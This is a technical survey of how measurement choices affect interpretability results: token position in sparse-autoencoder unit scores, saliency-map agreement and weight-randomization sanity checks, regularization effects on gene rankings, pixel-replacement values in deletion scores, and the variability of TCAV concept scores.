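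*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) shows that measuring a unit's effect at the token where it is most active can distort comparisons between autoencoders, because that token may differ from one autoencoder to another. Suppose a unit for the word "bank" is most active at "river bank" in one autoencoder and at "bank loan" in another. In both autoencoders, switching the unit off changes the predictions by 0.2 at "river bank" and by 0.6 at "bank loan". The usual procedure would report a difference of 0.4 between the autoencoders, although the effect at each token is the same in both.

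To see how common this is, Noël compared six autoencoders that Google released for the same model and layer. For each pair, Noël matched units that pointed in similar directions. The two autoencoders gave the same token for only 30–48% of the matched units, depending on the pair. Even among nearly identical units, agreement was at most about 60%.

These autoencoders differ in too many ways to show how much the token choice affects the scores. Noël therefore trained six new ones for each of two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B. All six started from the same random weights, so that a given unit meant the same thing in each, and differed in one training choice, such as the learning rate. Noël then measured each unit at tokens selected using each autoencoder, and again at tokens common to all six.

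Part of the variation in scores looked like disagreement between autoencoders about particular units. Measuring all six autoencoders at the same tokens reduced that part from 7.6% of the variation to 0.0% (too small to detect) for Gemma-2-2B, and from 11.9% to 2.4% for Gemma-3-1B. Most of the apparent disagreement therefore came from measuring at different tokens. This test covers only units that were active in all six autoencoders at the same tokens, about 55% of those evaluated for Gemma-2-2B and 35% for Gemma-3-1B. Noël found that the excluded units tended to be less consistent, so the autoencoders may disagree more about them.

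Noël's first draft had made this mistake. In it, Noël used each autoencoder's preferred tokens and concluded that a unit's importance was not a property of the unit. Noël withdrew that claim after the common-token test. None of the five earlier papers Noël checked fully reported where the measurements were taken, although one described using a single selected token. The researchers may have controlled for position without reporting it.

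Other unreported choices can reverse a result. Noël compared the least frequently active units of a trained autoencoder with similar units of an untrained one. Switching off the trained units had 0.68 times the effect of switching off the untrained ones. When Noël divided the effects by the size of the change that switching the units off made, the ratio was 1.69. Both differences were statistically significant.

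Noël separately tried to rebuild a detector from a 2026 paper by Cho and colleagues. With the published settings, the rebuilt detector found only 41% to 44% as many units as the paper reported, and Noël could not explain the gap. Noël did not dispute the paper's main causal claim.

AI agents also did much of this re-examination, writing and running the analysis code, carrying out the experiments and drafting text, while Noël took responsibility for the claims. One error shows why such work needs checking. After a correction to how the program sampled units, the analysis kept reading the old files, so it compared two sizes of test set using samples that shared only 7 of 240 units. Noël recalculated the affected numbers and added a check that blocks such comparisons.

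### Low power or a different model

As in many failed reruns, it was unclear whether the smaller model, Gemma-3-1B, lacked the effect or the study had too little power to detect it. Before looking at the data, Noël wrote down predictions and a decision rule for distinguishing these explanations. The paper doesn't report the rule's result separately, but it repeats the main comparison with 96, 384 and 1,536 passages of text, which helps to tell the two explanations apart.

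The comparison uses a reliability coefficient, which estimates how well the scores of units in one set of autoencoders would predict their scores in another:

$$R = \frac{v_{\text{units}}}{v_{\text{units}} + v_{\text{disagreement}} + v_{\text{residual}}/n}$$

Each *v* is an amount of variance, and *n* is the number of autoencoders. Measuring at common tokens reduces the disagreement term, which raises *R*. With 384 passages, *R* rose from 0.738 to 0.869 for Gemma-2-2B and from 0.634 to 0.767 for Gemma-3-1B.

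| | 96 passages | 384 passages | 1,536 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same most active token, Gemma-2-2B | 18.1% | 13.9% | 10.0% |
| Same most active token, Gemma-3-1B | 13.6% | 11.3% | 9.4% |
| Gain in *R* from common tokens, Gemma-2-2B | 0.082 | 0.130 | 0.186 |
| Gain in *R* from common tokens, Gemma-3-1B | 0.046 | 0.138 | 0.362 |

Gemma-3-1B's gain rose as the amount of text grew, which suggests that the smallest test had low statistical power. If the model lacked the effect, the gain should have stayed near zero. Part of the increase came from units that entered the comparison only when there was more text, but among the 32 units present at all three amounts of text, the gain still rose from 0.046 to 0.082 to 0.176.

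The evidence is still weaker for the smaller model, Gemma-3-1B, than for the larger one. When Noël used a different rule to select the common tokens, with 384 passages, the smaller model's gain was only 0.037 (95% confidence interval −0.046 to 0.171). That rule left 36 units, and Noël could not tell whether the effect had weakened or the sample was too small to show it.

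## How saliency maps change with the trained model and the test settings

A rerun usually changes several things at once, so when its saliency maps differ from the published ones, the cause is hard to identify. Some researchers have instead changed a single factor, such as the training run, the strength of a penalty during training or the colour that replaces removed pixels. Their experiments show that two equally accurate models can have very different attributions, and that evaluation settings can determine which attribution method looks best. Such settings also affect the results of a well-known test in which researchers replace a network's weights with random numbers to see whether its maps change.

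### Retrained networks for chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, measured how much saliency maps change between networks trained for the same task. They used two public chest X-ray datasets, one with 10,675 images for detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and one with 14,863 images for detecting pneumonia. For each disease, they trained two InceptionV3 networks and one DenseNet121 network, both common image classification architectures at the time.

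They tested eight attribution methods. Five were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients. The sixth, Guided Backpropagation, discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network. The seventh, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies the Guided Backpropagation result by the Grad-CAM map. The eighth, XRAI, divides the image into regions and scores each one with Integrated Gradients.

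To compare two maps, they used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which combines differences in brightness, contrast and pattern. For maps *x* and *y* with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_xy, the standard formula is approximately

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2} \times \frac{2\sigma_{xy}}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}$$

The full SSIM formula adds small constants to avoid division by zero, and software usually averages the result over many small windows. If the first map gives four pixels scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and the second gives them 0.6, 0.8, 0 and 0.2, the SSIM is 0.80. Halving every score in the second map lowers the SSIM to 0.51, although it doesn't change how that map ranks the pixels.

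Arun and colleagues counted a method as passing if its average SSIM was above 0.5, which they describe as the midpoint between no similarity and identity. This threshold is arbitrary, and SSIM can be negative.

| | Pneumothorax, two InceptionV3 networks | Pneumothorax, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 | Pneumonia, two InceptionV3 networks | Pneumonia, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
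| Highest SSIM | 0.643 (XRAI) | 0.487 (XRAI) | 0.836 (XRAI) | 0.754 (XRAI) |
| Lowest SSIM | 0.176 (SmoothGrad) | 0.169 (plain gradient) | 0.270 (SmoothGrad) | 0.184 (SmoothGrad) |
| Methods above 0.5 | XRAI, Guided Grad-CAM | None | XRAI, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation | XRAI, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM |

As a stricter comparison, the team also trained pairs of networks to locate the disease directly. The outputs of these pairs had an SSIM of 0.976 for pneumothorax and 0.802 for pneumonia, and only XRAI on pneumonia scored higher. But both networks in a pair were trained to match the same outlines or boxes drawn by people. A classifier is trained only on whether the disease is present, so its training doesn't specify which pixels it should use.

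For pneumonia, all eight methods agreed less across architectures than between the two InceptionV3 networks. For pneumothorax, only five did, and SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients went the other way. Arun and colleagues did not test the cause. Differences in performance are an unlikely explanation. For pneumothorax, the two InceptionV3 networks had AUCs of 0.889 and 0.907, and the DenseNet121 had 0.909. (The AUC is the probability that a network scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one.)

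Shared starting weights may be part of the reason. All the classifiers started from weights already trained on ImageNet, so the two InceptionV3 networks were nearly identical before they were trained on X-rays. The DenseNet121 differed from them in both starting weights and architecture. Two InceptionV3 networks trained from scratch might therefore agree less than the two in the table.

High agreement between maps isn't necessarily a good sign either. When the team replaced all the weights of a pneumothorax network with random numbers, the new XRAI maps had an SSIM of 0.814 with the originals. That is higher than the 0.643 between two trained networks, so much of XRAI's stability probably comes from the X-ray rather than from what the network learned. A map that always highlighted the average position of the disease would agree perfectly across networks. On the pneumonia images, such a map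 located the disease better than seven of the eight methods.

The ranking of methods may also depend on how researchers measure agreement. In a shorter paper on the same pneumonia collection, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 0.6 in the four-pixel example whether or not the second map is faint. By this measure, Grad-CAM, not XRAI, agreed best across architectures. However, the InceptionV3 network in the shorter paper also had a higher AUC (0.98 instead of 0.936), so the measure may not be the only reason the rankings differ.

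### Why equally good networks can have different maps

Two networks can give identical outputs across a dataset and still have different, correct attributions. Suppose two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, always have the same value in the data, and one model outputs *x*₁ while the other outputs *x*₂. Their predictions never differ on this data, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each gradient correctly describes its own model. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, are therefore too strict when they argue that an attribution method should give identical results for any two networks whose outputs match across a dataset.

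Arun and colleagues point out that a chest tube in an X-ray implies a pneumothorax, because doctors insert the tube to treat it. One network could therefore learn to detect pneumothorax from the tube and another from the edge of the collapsed lung. Their saliency maps should then differ, so a team that retrained the network and got a different map would not have refuted the published one.

Retraining may therefore help explain some mismatches in published reruns, such as those in the CIFAR-10 curves for label-free explanations and in the bird heatmaps that Eriksson and colleagues could not reproduce.

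### Gene panels and the hyperparameter grid

Attributions can differ because of deliberate choices as well as random variation between training runs. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) shows that one such choice, the strength of regularization, can systematically change attributions while barely changing accuracy. The study used logistic regression, a simple model that gives each gene a weight, to distinguish tumours from normal tissue based on gene activity. Regularization is a penalty during training that keeps these weights small. Bensmail split the patients into training and test groups in 100 ways and tried 100 penalty strengths on each split, producing 10,000 models.

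The most and least strongly regularized models differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but they relied on different genes. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes in 73 of 100 divisions when regularization was strong and in none when it was weak. CCK was among the top 50 in 2 divisions when regularization was strong and in 87 when it was weak.

An invented example with linear regression, a related model, shows how this can happen. Genes A and B have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and gene C is unrelated to both. Their correlations with the outcome are 0.54, 0.60 and 0.30. With *S* for the correlations among the genes, *s* for their correlations with the outcome and λ for the strength of the penalty, the weights are

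$$w = (S + \lambda I)^{-1} s$$

| Penalty | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Top two genes | Correlation of predictions with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | B and C | 0.67 |
| λ = 9 | 0.049 | 0.056 | 0.030 | B and A | 0.65 |

Without a penalty, the model gives gene A no weight because gene B already contains the same information. With a strong penalty, the model spreads the weight over A and B, and A replaces C in the top two, although the predictions are almost equally good in both cases.

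Researchers often train models with a range of penalty strengths (a hyperparameter grid) and average their attributions. Bensmail simulated 350 researchers who did this with differently centred grids and each reported the top 50 genes. The reported panel shared 41 of its 50 genes with the most similar single model, but the most similar model varied with the centre of the grid (rank correlation 0.92).

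A conventional grid recovered about 3 of the 11 genes found only in the most strongly regularized models. Centring the grid on those models raised the number to about 9. None of 50 simulated reports from the conventional grid included HMGCS2.

Bensmail also reconstructed a published workflow for finding disease markers and refitted it on 20 resamples of its patients. The most similar refit contained only 23 of the 50 genes in the averaged panel, and none of the 50 appeared in all 20 refits. Evaluating the models on the same patients did not remove these differences, which therefore came from the models themselves.

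Not every type of model behaved this way. When Bensmail varied only the random seed of a gradient-boosted ensemble, which combines many small decision trees, the attributions mostly agreed. With a regularized linear model, however, a second team could use the original data, match the published accuracy and still report different genes because its grid had a different centre.

### The colour that replaces removed pixels

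Deletion scores and similar measures can change with the value that replaces each removed pixel, even when the model and its saliency maps stay the same.

Suppose a model's score is the brightness of pixel 1 minus 1.5 times the brightness of pixel 2. If pixel 1 has a brightness of 0.9 and pixel 2 has a brightness of 0.1, the score is 0.75.

| Replacement | Change after removing pixel 1 | Change after removing pixel 2 |
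|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | −0.90 | +0.15 |
| White (1) | +0.10 | −1.35 |

When deleted pixels are replaced with black, a map that ranks pixel 1 first gets the better deletion score, but when they are replaced with white, the map with the opposite ranking does. Both results are correct because the two tests measure how the model responds to different changes.

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues examined this effect on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a pretrained ResNet-50. They scored nine attribution methods with six measures that depend on removing or restoring pixels, and repeated each measure with black, white and two kinds of random value as replacements. They also included three dummy maps that contained no information about the network: random noise, the output of an edge detector and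 a blob in the centre of the image.

To compare the rankings, they used Kendall's τ. If a ranking has no ties, and *p* pairs of methods keep their order while *q* pairs swap, then

$$\tau = \frac{p-q}{p+q}$$

A τ of 1 means that two rankings are identical. For the deletion score, which Stassin and colleagues call Pixel Flipping, τ between two replacement values was sometimes below 0.2. At τ = 0.2, 40% of the pairs of methods switch order, so a claim that one method beats another could easily depend on the replacement colour. Selectivity was the only measure for which τ stayed above 0.85 for every pair of replacement values. It removes square patches instead of separate pixels, and perhaps replacing a whole patch disrupts the image in much the same way whatever colour is used.

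However, a measure that is stable across colours isn't necessarily valid. On ResNet-50, both Selectivity and the deletion score ranked random noise highly. None of the six measures consistently ranked all three dummy maps low across the networks and datasets.

Stassin and colleagues recommend reporting results for several replacement values. Eriksson and colleagues did this in their rerun of "Why Not Other Classes?", so their finding is more reliable than a ranking based on a single replacement colour.

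### Replacing a network's weights with random numbers

If nobody knows the correct map, researchers can at least check whether a map depends on the network it is supposed to explain. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, proposed a way to do so:

1. Compute a saliency map for an image with the trained network.
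2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers.
3. Compute the map again for the same image and compare it with the original.
4. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.

The network's accuracy collapses during the test, so a saliency map that explains what the network has learned should change. The test used 200 ImageNet photographs with an Inception v3 network and 200 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It measured the similarity between maps with Spearman's rank correlation.

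On ImageNet, maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change, however much of the network was random. For the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, the correlation fell at first and then stayed fairly steady as the network deteriorated further. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that random networks produce explanations similar to those of trained ones. They suspected that the maps mostly reflect simple features, such as edges, which the architecture picks up even without training.

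### Signs and black pixels

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, objected that two choices in the analysis had created much of the similarity. Both had helped invent Integrated Gradients, and their reply covers only that method and the MNIST digits.

Their first objection was that Adebayo and colleagues had taken absolute values before comparing the maps. This makes a pixel look the same in both maps even if it counts strongly for a digit in the trained network and strongly against it in the random one.

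The second concerned the black background. Integrated Gradients started from a black image here, so a pixel that is already black always scores zero, whatever the network has learned. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and these shared zeros raise the rank correlation between maps. Suppose eight of ten pixels are black and the other two score 1 and 2 in one map but 2 and 1 in the other. The correlation over all ten pixels is still 0.975.

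Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test on 50 digits.

| Comparison | Approximate correlation after randomization |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | 1.0 |
| Absolute values, without black pixels | 0.4 |
| Signs kept, all pixels | 0.0 |

The remaining correlation of 0.4 comes from the images themselves, because Integrated Gradients multiplies a pixel's average gradient by its brightness, which is the same for both networks. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied images by pairs of random vectors, the absolute values of the products had an average correlation of 0.424. The absolute values would therefore have a correlation of about 0.4 even if the networks' gradients had nothing in common.

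In their reply, Sundararajan and Taly refute the claim that Integrated Gradients on MNIST barely depends on the weights. Their reply is less successful as a defence of the pictures people see, because many displays show only absolute values, and in those the maps of trained and random networks do look alike. They agree that more work is needed on how viewers interpret the pictures, and they say explicitly that they have not shown attribution methods to be trustworthy.

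*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), a longer paper by the group behind the original test, took these objections into account and reported correlations with and without signs. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed its tests, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. The earlier paper was more critical of the plain gradient.

The longer paper added a second test, in which the network learns from randomly shuffled labels. Such a network can memorize over 95% of its training images but does no better than chance on new ones, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

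*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also used a one-layer network to explain why untrained networks can produce plausible maps. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the surrounding nine units are active. In an even patch of sky, the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At the outline of a bird, the pattern of active units changes, and so does the gradient. The map therefore traces outlines even with random weights, and people tend to see outlines as a sensible explanation.

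### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that an attribution method can fail the test, which compares maps from trained and random networks, because of the images used. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A map from a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map from a random network may do the same because the network responds to whatever is in the image. The two maps then look alike even if the method depends heavily on the weights. Many ImageNet photographs have a similar problem because they show a single centred object.

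Their solution was to average the difference between trained and random networks over several tasks to which the same image could belong:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big] \cdot \Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here *S* is the saliency map, *M*ₜ is a network trained on task *t* and *M′* is a random network. Suppose a pixel scores 0.9 in the random network, 0.9 in a network that recognizes digits and 0.1 in a network that checks whether half of the digit is missing. If both tasks are equally likely, the trained network's score minus the random network's score averages 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = −0.4. Testing only the digit task would have given a difference of 0 and suggested that the weights don't affect the pixel's score.

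Yona and Greenfeld built several tasks in which the correct region was known. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first of two groups. The network was about 77% accurate. The trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while maps from a random network highlighted both photographs. This held for both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient, although only the plain gradient had passed the original test.

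The evidence consists of example maps from only two attribution methods, without similarity scores. But the espresso maps are enough to disprove the general claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the network's weights. They don't change the original ImageNet result, so someone who uses Guided Backpropagation on ordinary photographs still can't rely on the map to show that a network has learned nothing.

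### The order of the layers and the pass mark

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022) criticizes a further setting, the practice of randomizing from the top layer down. A small network shows why the order can matter. It has one layer of hidden units between the pixels and the output, and its gradient for pixel *i* is

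$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = \sum_k v_k\, a_k\, W_{ki}$$

*W* stands for the weights from the pixels to the hidden units and *v* for the weights from those units to the output. The factor *a* is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. Randomizing the top layer changes *v* but not *W* or *a*, so a pixel connected only to inactive units keeps a gradient of zero. Some similarity between the maps is therefore unavoidable until the test also randomizes the lower layer, and it doesn't show that the method ignores the top weights.

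Adebayo and colleagues also randomized each layer separately, so that their test didn't rely entirely on the top-down order. But many later studies use only the top-down version. In the X-ray experiments, Guided Backpropagation stayed above the limit for passing until Arun and colleagues randomized the lowest layer, so whether it passed depended on how far down the network they randomized.

Whether a method passed also depended on the limit. Arun and colleagues kept the signs of the map values and compared maps by SSIM. They set each method's limit at the average SSIM between its maps for two different X-rays, taken over 50 random pairs. A method passed if the SSIM between its maps from the trained and fully random networks was below that limit. Each cell below gives the SSIM after full randomization, followed by the limit.

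| Method | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.250 / 0.239 (fail) | 0.173 / 0.200 (pass) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 / 0.314 (fail) | 0.253 / 0.315 (pass) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.306 / 0.239 (fail) | 0.230 / 0.212 (fail) |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 0.567 / 0.501 (fail) | 0.324 / 0.600 (pass) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 / 0.435 (pass) | 0.369 / 0.542 (pass) |
| XRAI | 0.814 / 0.631 (fail) | 0.723 / 0.646 (fail) |
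| Guided Backpropagation | 0.355 / 0.359 (pass) | 0.234 / 0.299 (pass) |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 / 0.627 (pass) | 0.494 / 0.564 (pass) |

Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which failed the original test, passed on both diseases in the X-ray study. The plain gradient, which had passed, failed on one. Different randomization code is unlikely to be the reason, because Julius Adebayo helped write the code for both studies. But the images, the similarity measure and the limit all changed, so we can't tell from the two studies which of these reversed the results.

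Some of the passes and fails are also too close to the limit to be reliable. Guided Backpropagation passed on pneumothorax by 0.004, but the standard deviation listed with its limit is 0.076, which gives an average over 50 pairs a standard error of about 0.011. It could have failed with a different 50 random pairs.

### Which conclusions survive

The warning against judging maps by their appearance has held up well. Random networks can produce convincing maps, and none of the replies disputes this. Grad-CAM's dependence on the weights is also fairly well supported. Grad-CAM passed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and on both X-ray collections, and its maps changed more than those of the other methods when the shorter X-ray paper measured change with rank correlation.

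The original MNIST evidence against Integrated Gradients depended on absolute values and black pixels. But the method failed on both X-ray collections even when signs were kept, so whether it is sensitive to the weights remains open. Guided Backpropagation's failure is specific to a particular combination of method, network and images. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, similarly concludes from Yona and Greenfeld that a failed test does not show that a method is generally insensitive to the weights.

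Passing the weight-randomization test is also weak evidence, since it shows only that a map changes with the weights, not that it highlights what the network uses. Stassin and colleagues found that random noise scores well on the test because it is different every time. Running the method twice on the same trained network would expose this particular failure.

Researchers still sometimes treat passing the randomization test as proof that a saliency map is accurate. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the top-down test with absolute rank correlation to a new model and found low similarity after randomization. The paper took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses, but the test can't show that.

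## How concept scores change with the examples and the software

Two teams can apply TCAV to the same trained network and still get different scores. Each team has to supply the concept images and random images that define the concept activation vector (CAV), and choose a layer of the network and a program for the calculation. If the scores differ only because the teams drew different random images, averaging over repeated draws will bring them closer together. Averaging does not remove differences caused by the concept images, the layer or the program.

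### How many random images a CAV needs

Each new draw of random images gives a slightly different CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out how quickly this variation shrinks as the number of random images, *N*, grows. They kept the concept images fixed because labelled examples are scarce. They measured the variation by summing the variances of all the CAV's components, which gives zero only if every draw produces the same vector.

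The CAV's variance is easiest to calculate for programs that skip the classifier and subtract the average activations of the random images from those of the concept images. The concept average stays fixed, so all the variance comes from the random average. The average of *N* independent draws has 1/*N* of the variance of a single draw, so using ten times as many random images reduces the CAV's variance to a tenth.

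Wenkmann and Garreau proved a similar result for CAVs fitted by logistic regression. As *N* grows,

$$\sqrt{N}\,(v_N - v_\infty) \rightarrow \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

Here *v*_N is the CAV fitted with *N* random images, *v*_∞ is the vector it approaches, and Σ is a fixed table of variances and covariances. For large *N*, the CAV's errors follow a bell curve whose width shrinks as 1/√*N*, so the variance shrinks as 1/*N*. The theorem has four assumptions:

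1. The random images surround the average concept image in activation space. Whichever direction one looks from that average, a minimum share of the random images lies that way.
2. The classifier's intercept, which sets how readily it answers "concept", falls at the right rate to offset the growing number of random images.
3. The CAV approaches a single limiting vector.
4. Extreme activations are rare. This holds for any layer whose activations have an upper and lower limit.

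The third assumption is that the CAV converges, and the theorem adds how fast. Deriving the variance from the theorem also requires a technical condition that rules out rare but enormous errors. Wenkmann and Garreau derived the same rate for the hinge loss, the fitting method that the original TCAV program uses by default.

They then measured the variation on four kinds of data: photographs, personal records used to predict income, film reviews, and images paired with text. They raised *N* from 10 to 300, fitted 50 CAVs at each value with newly drawn random examples, and repeated the procedure ten times. They concluded that the variance fell roughly as 1/*N* for all four. The layer, the scaling of the activations and the strength of regularization changed the amount of variation, but it still declined as *N* grew. Using more concept examples also made the CAVs more stable.

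### Why the score may not settle

The variance of each image's derivative along the CAV also falls as 1/*N*, but the TCAV score depends only on the signs of these derivatives. A tiny change in the CAV can switch the sign of a derivative that is close to zero.

Suppose 80 of 100 zebra photographs have clearly positive derivatives for stripes and the other 20 have derivatives that hover around zero. If those 20 derivatives switched sign independently, the TCAV score would have a standard deviation of 0.022. But all the photographs share one CAV, so the derivatives of photographs with similar gradients switch together. If all 20 do, the score is either 0.80 or 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.10, no matter how small the changes in the CAV are.

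Wenkmann and Garreau use this mechanism to explain the unexpected experimental finding that, in many settings, the variance of the TCAV score fell at first and then levelled off. They support the explanation with an informal argument and experiments, but do not prove it. Strictly, only an image whose derivative approaches exactly zero keeps switching forever. If the derivative approaches a small positive value, the image eventually stops switching, but that may take far more than 300 random images.

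They fitted curves of the form *a*/*N* + *b* to their measurements, where *b* is the variance that remains however large *N* becomes. The table gives values calculated from these curves for one layer of a ResNet-50, averaged over the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted".

| Way of fitting the CAV | CAV variance, *N* = 10 | CAV variance, *N* = 300 | TCAV score variance, *N* = 10 | TCAV score variance, *N* = 300 |
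|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.735 | 0.035 | 0.0046 | 0.0005 |
| Logistic regression | 0.871 | 0.126 | 0.0053 | 0.0015 |
| Hinge loss | 0.789 | 0.498 | 0.0048 | 0.0031 |

If the variance of the CAV fell exactly as 1/*N*, it would be 30 times smaller at 300 images than at 10. It is 21 times smaller for the difference of means, 7 times smaller for logistic regression and only 1.6 times smaller for the hinge loss. "Roughly 1/*N*" therefore describes the hinge-loss result poorly, and people who use the original program's default may gain little from adding random images. The theorem applies as *N* grows without limit, and 300 images may be too few. Randomness in the fitting procedure could also contribute to the smaller-than-expected reductions.

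The table also gives some reason to doubt the explanation for the plateau. The variance of the TCAV score levels off at the highest value where the CAV remains most variable, so part of the plateau may come from CAVs that have not stabilized. The same pattern appears in one layer of a text classifier, where the fitted variance of the score levelled off at 0.0226 (a standard deviation of 0.15) with logistic regression but fell almost to zero with the difference of means.

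### Dividing a fixed number of random images

A team that has *R* random images can use them all for one CAV or divide them into *s* equal sets, fit a CAV to each set and average the *s* scores. Averaging *s* independent scores divides their variance by *s*. If the variance of one score is *a*/*N* + *b*, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{1}{s}\left(\frac{a}{R/s} + b\right) = \frac{a}{R} + \frac{b}{s}$$

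Dividing the images into sets leaves the first term unchanged and shrinks the second. With the fitted values for logistic regression in the table above, a single score computed from 2,000 random images has a variance of 0.00136, and an average over 20 sets of 100 has a variance of about 0.00009. When Wenkmann and Garreau divided 2,000 images this way, the variance of the average fell as the number of sets grew.

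For a fixed budget, they therefore recommend averaging over many sets of modest size to get a stable TCAV score, but using one large set and the difference of means to get the vector itself, for example to steer a model's behaviour. They cite an earlier finding that the difference of means is about 46 times faster than logistic regression. They also warn that users should work out again how many images they need for each new network, layer or program.

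Making the sets very small can shift the average TCAV score, and the variance doesn't measure this shift. Suppose an image's derivative along the CAV approaches 0.1 as the number of random images per set, *N*, grows, and has a standard deviation of 1/√*N*. If the bell-curve approximation holds, the derivative is positive in 62% of fits with 10 random images and in 96% of fits with 300. For a class of such images, the average TCAV score would be 0.62 with small sets and 0.96 with large ones. Two teams using these different set sizes could each measure their average very precisely and still disagree. A team rerunning the experiment should therefore keep the original number of random images per set, or show that changing it doesn't shift the average.

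### Significance and the number of fits

Kim and colleagues kept a concept only if a t-test showed that its average TCAV score differed from 0.5. The result of this test depends on how many times the team fitted the CAV. Suppose the scores have a mean of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.2. With 50 fits and with 10 fits, the test gives

$$t_{50} = \frac{0.58 - 0.5}{0.2/\sqrt{50}} = 2.83, \qquad t_{10} = \frac{0.58 - 0.5}{0.2/\sqrt{10}} = 1.26$$

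The average score is the same with 50 CAVs as with 10, but the result is statistically significant with 50 (p ≈ 0.007) and not with 10 (p ≈ 0.24). A team that fitted only 10 CAVs to save time could therefore report that the concept's effect had disappeared. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.52 to 0.64 with 50 fits and 0.44 to 0.72 with 10, give a more accurate picture because they show that the smaller experiment is fully compatible with the larger one.

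A team can also make a trivial effect significant by fitting more CAVs. An average score of 0.51 with the same standard deviation gives t = 2.24 after 2,000 fits. The extra fits take only computing time, and they don't test whether the result holds for other concept images or another training run of the network. A small p-value means only that the average is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of random images.

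### Different concept images

Changing the concept images can alter the CAV far more than redrawing the random ones. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* reports a direct test on one network, a ResNet18 scene classifier. The experiment fitted CAVs for the same 32 concepts on each of two labelled image collections, ADE20k with 19,733 images and Pascal with 10,103.

The CAVs from both collections recognized their concepts well, with average AUCs of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.078 according to the paper's text and 0.087 according to its table. The similarity was 0.267 for "ceiling" and −0.024 for "rock".

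An invented example shows how two good CAVs for one concept can give results with opposite signs. One unit in a layer responds to fur and another to grass. In the first collection of pictures, dogs appear in many settings, so the CAV for "dog" is (1, 0). In the second, the dogs are all on grass and the other pictures are indoors, so grass alone separates them and the CAV is (0, 1). If the gradient for the class "cornfield" is (−1, 2), the derivative is −1 along the first CAV and 2 along the second.

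The real collections differed similarly, with dogs in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. When a simpler method explained the same network's predictions as a weighted sum of concepts, "dog" was among the most important concepts for cornfields with Pascal but not with ADE20k. A third method, which labels individual neurons, gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels with the two collections. It labelled one neuron "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

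*Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* recommends concept images that resemble the network's training data. This is sensible advice, but the paper's test of TCAV covers only one network, and low similarity between CAVs doesn't prove that their TCAV scores differ. Isolating the effect of the image collection would also require measuring the similarity between CAVs fitted to separate halves of the same collection. Even so, a team that reruns an experiment without the original concept images may be testing a different concept under the same name.

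### Layers, related concepts and position

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, studied three other reasons why TCAV scores can mislead. They used ImageNet photographs and Elements, an artificial dataset of coloured and textured shapes in which they controlled how the concepts related to the classes.

The first reason concept scores change is the choice of layer. In a network trained on Elements to recognize solid red squares, the concept "cross" had a positive influence when measured at one layer and a negative influence at a neighbouring one. The CAVs in every layer tested separated the shape concepts with more than 93% accuracy, so poor CAVs don't explain the contradiction. In a ResNet-50, stripes had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" when measured at a late layer, while earlier layers showed no sensitivity.

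To see how common such conflicts were, Nicolson and colleagues compared each significant TCAV score with the average score for random CAVs in the same layer:

$$\text{consistency} = \left|\,2\left(\frac{\text{layers with a score above the random average}}{\text{all layers}} - 0.5\right)\right|$$

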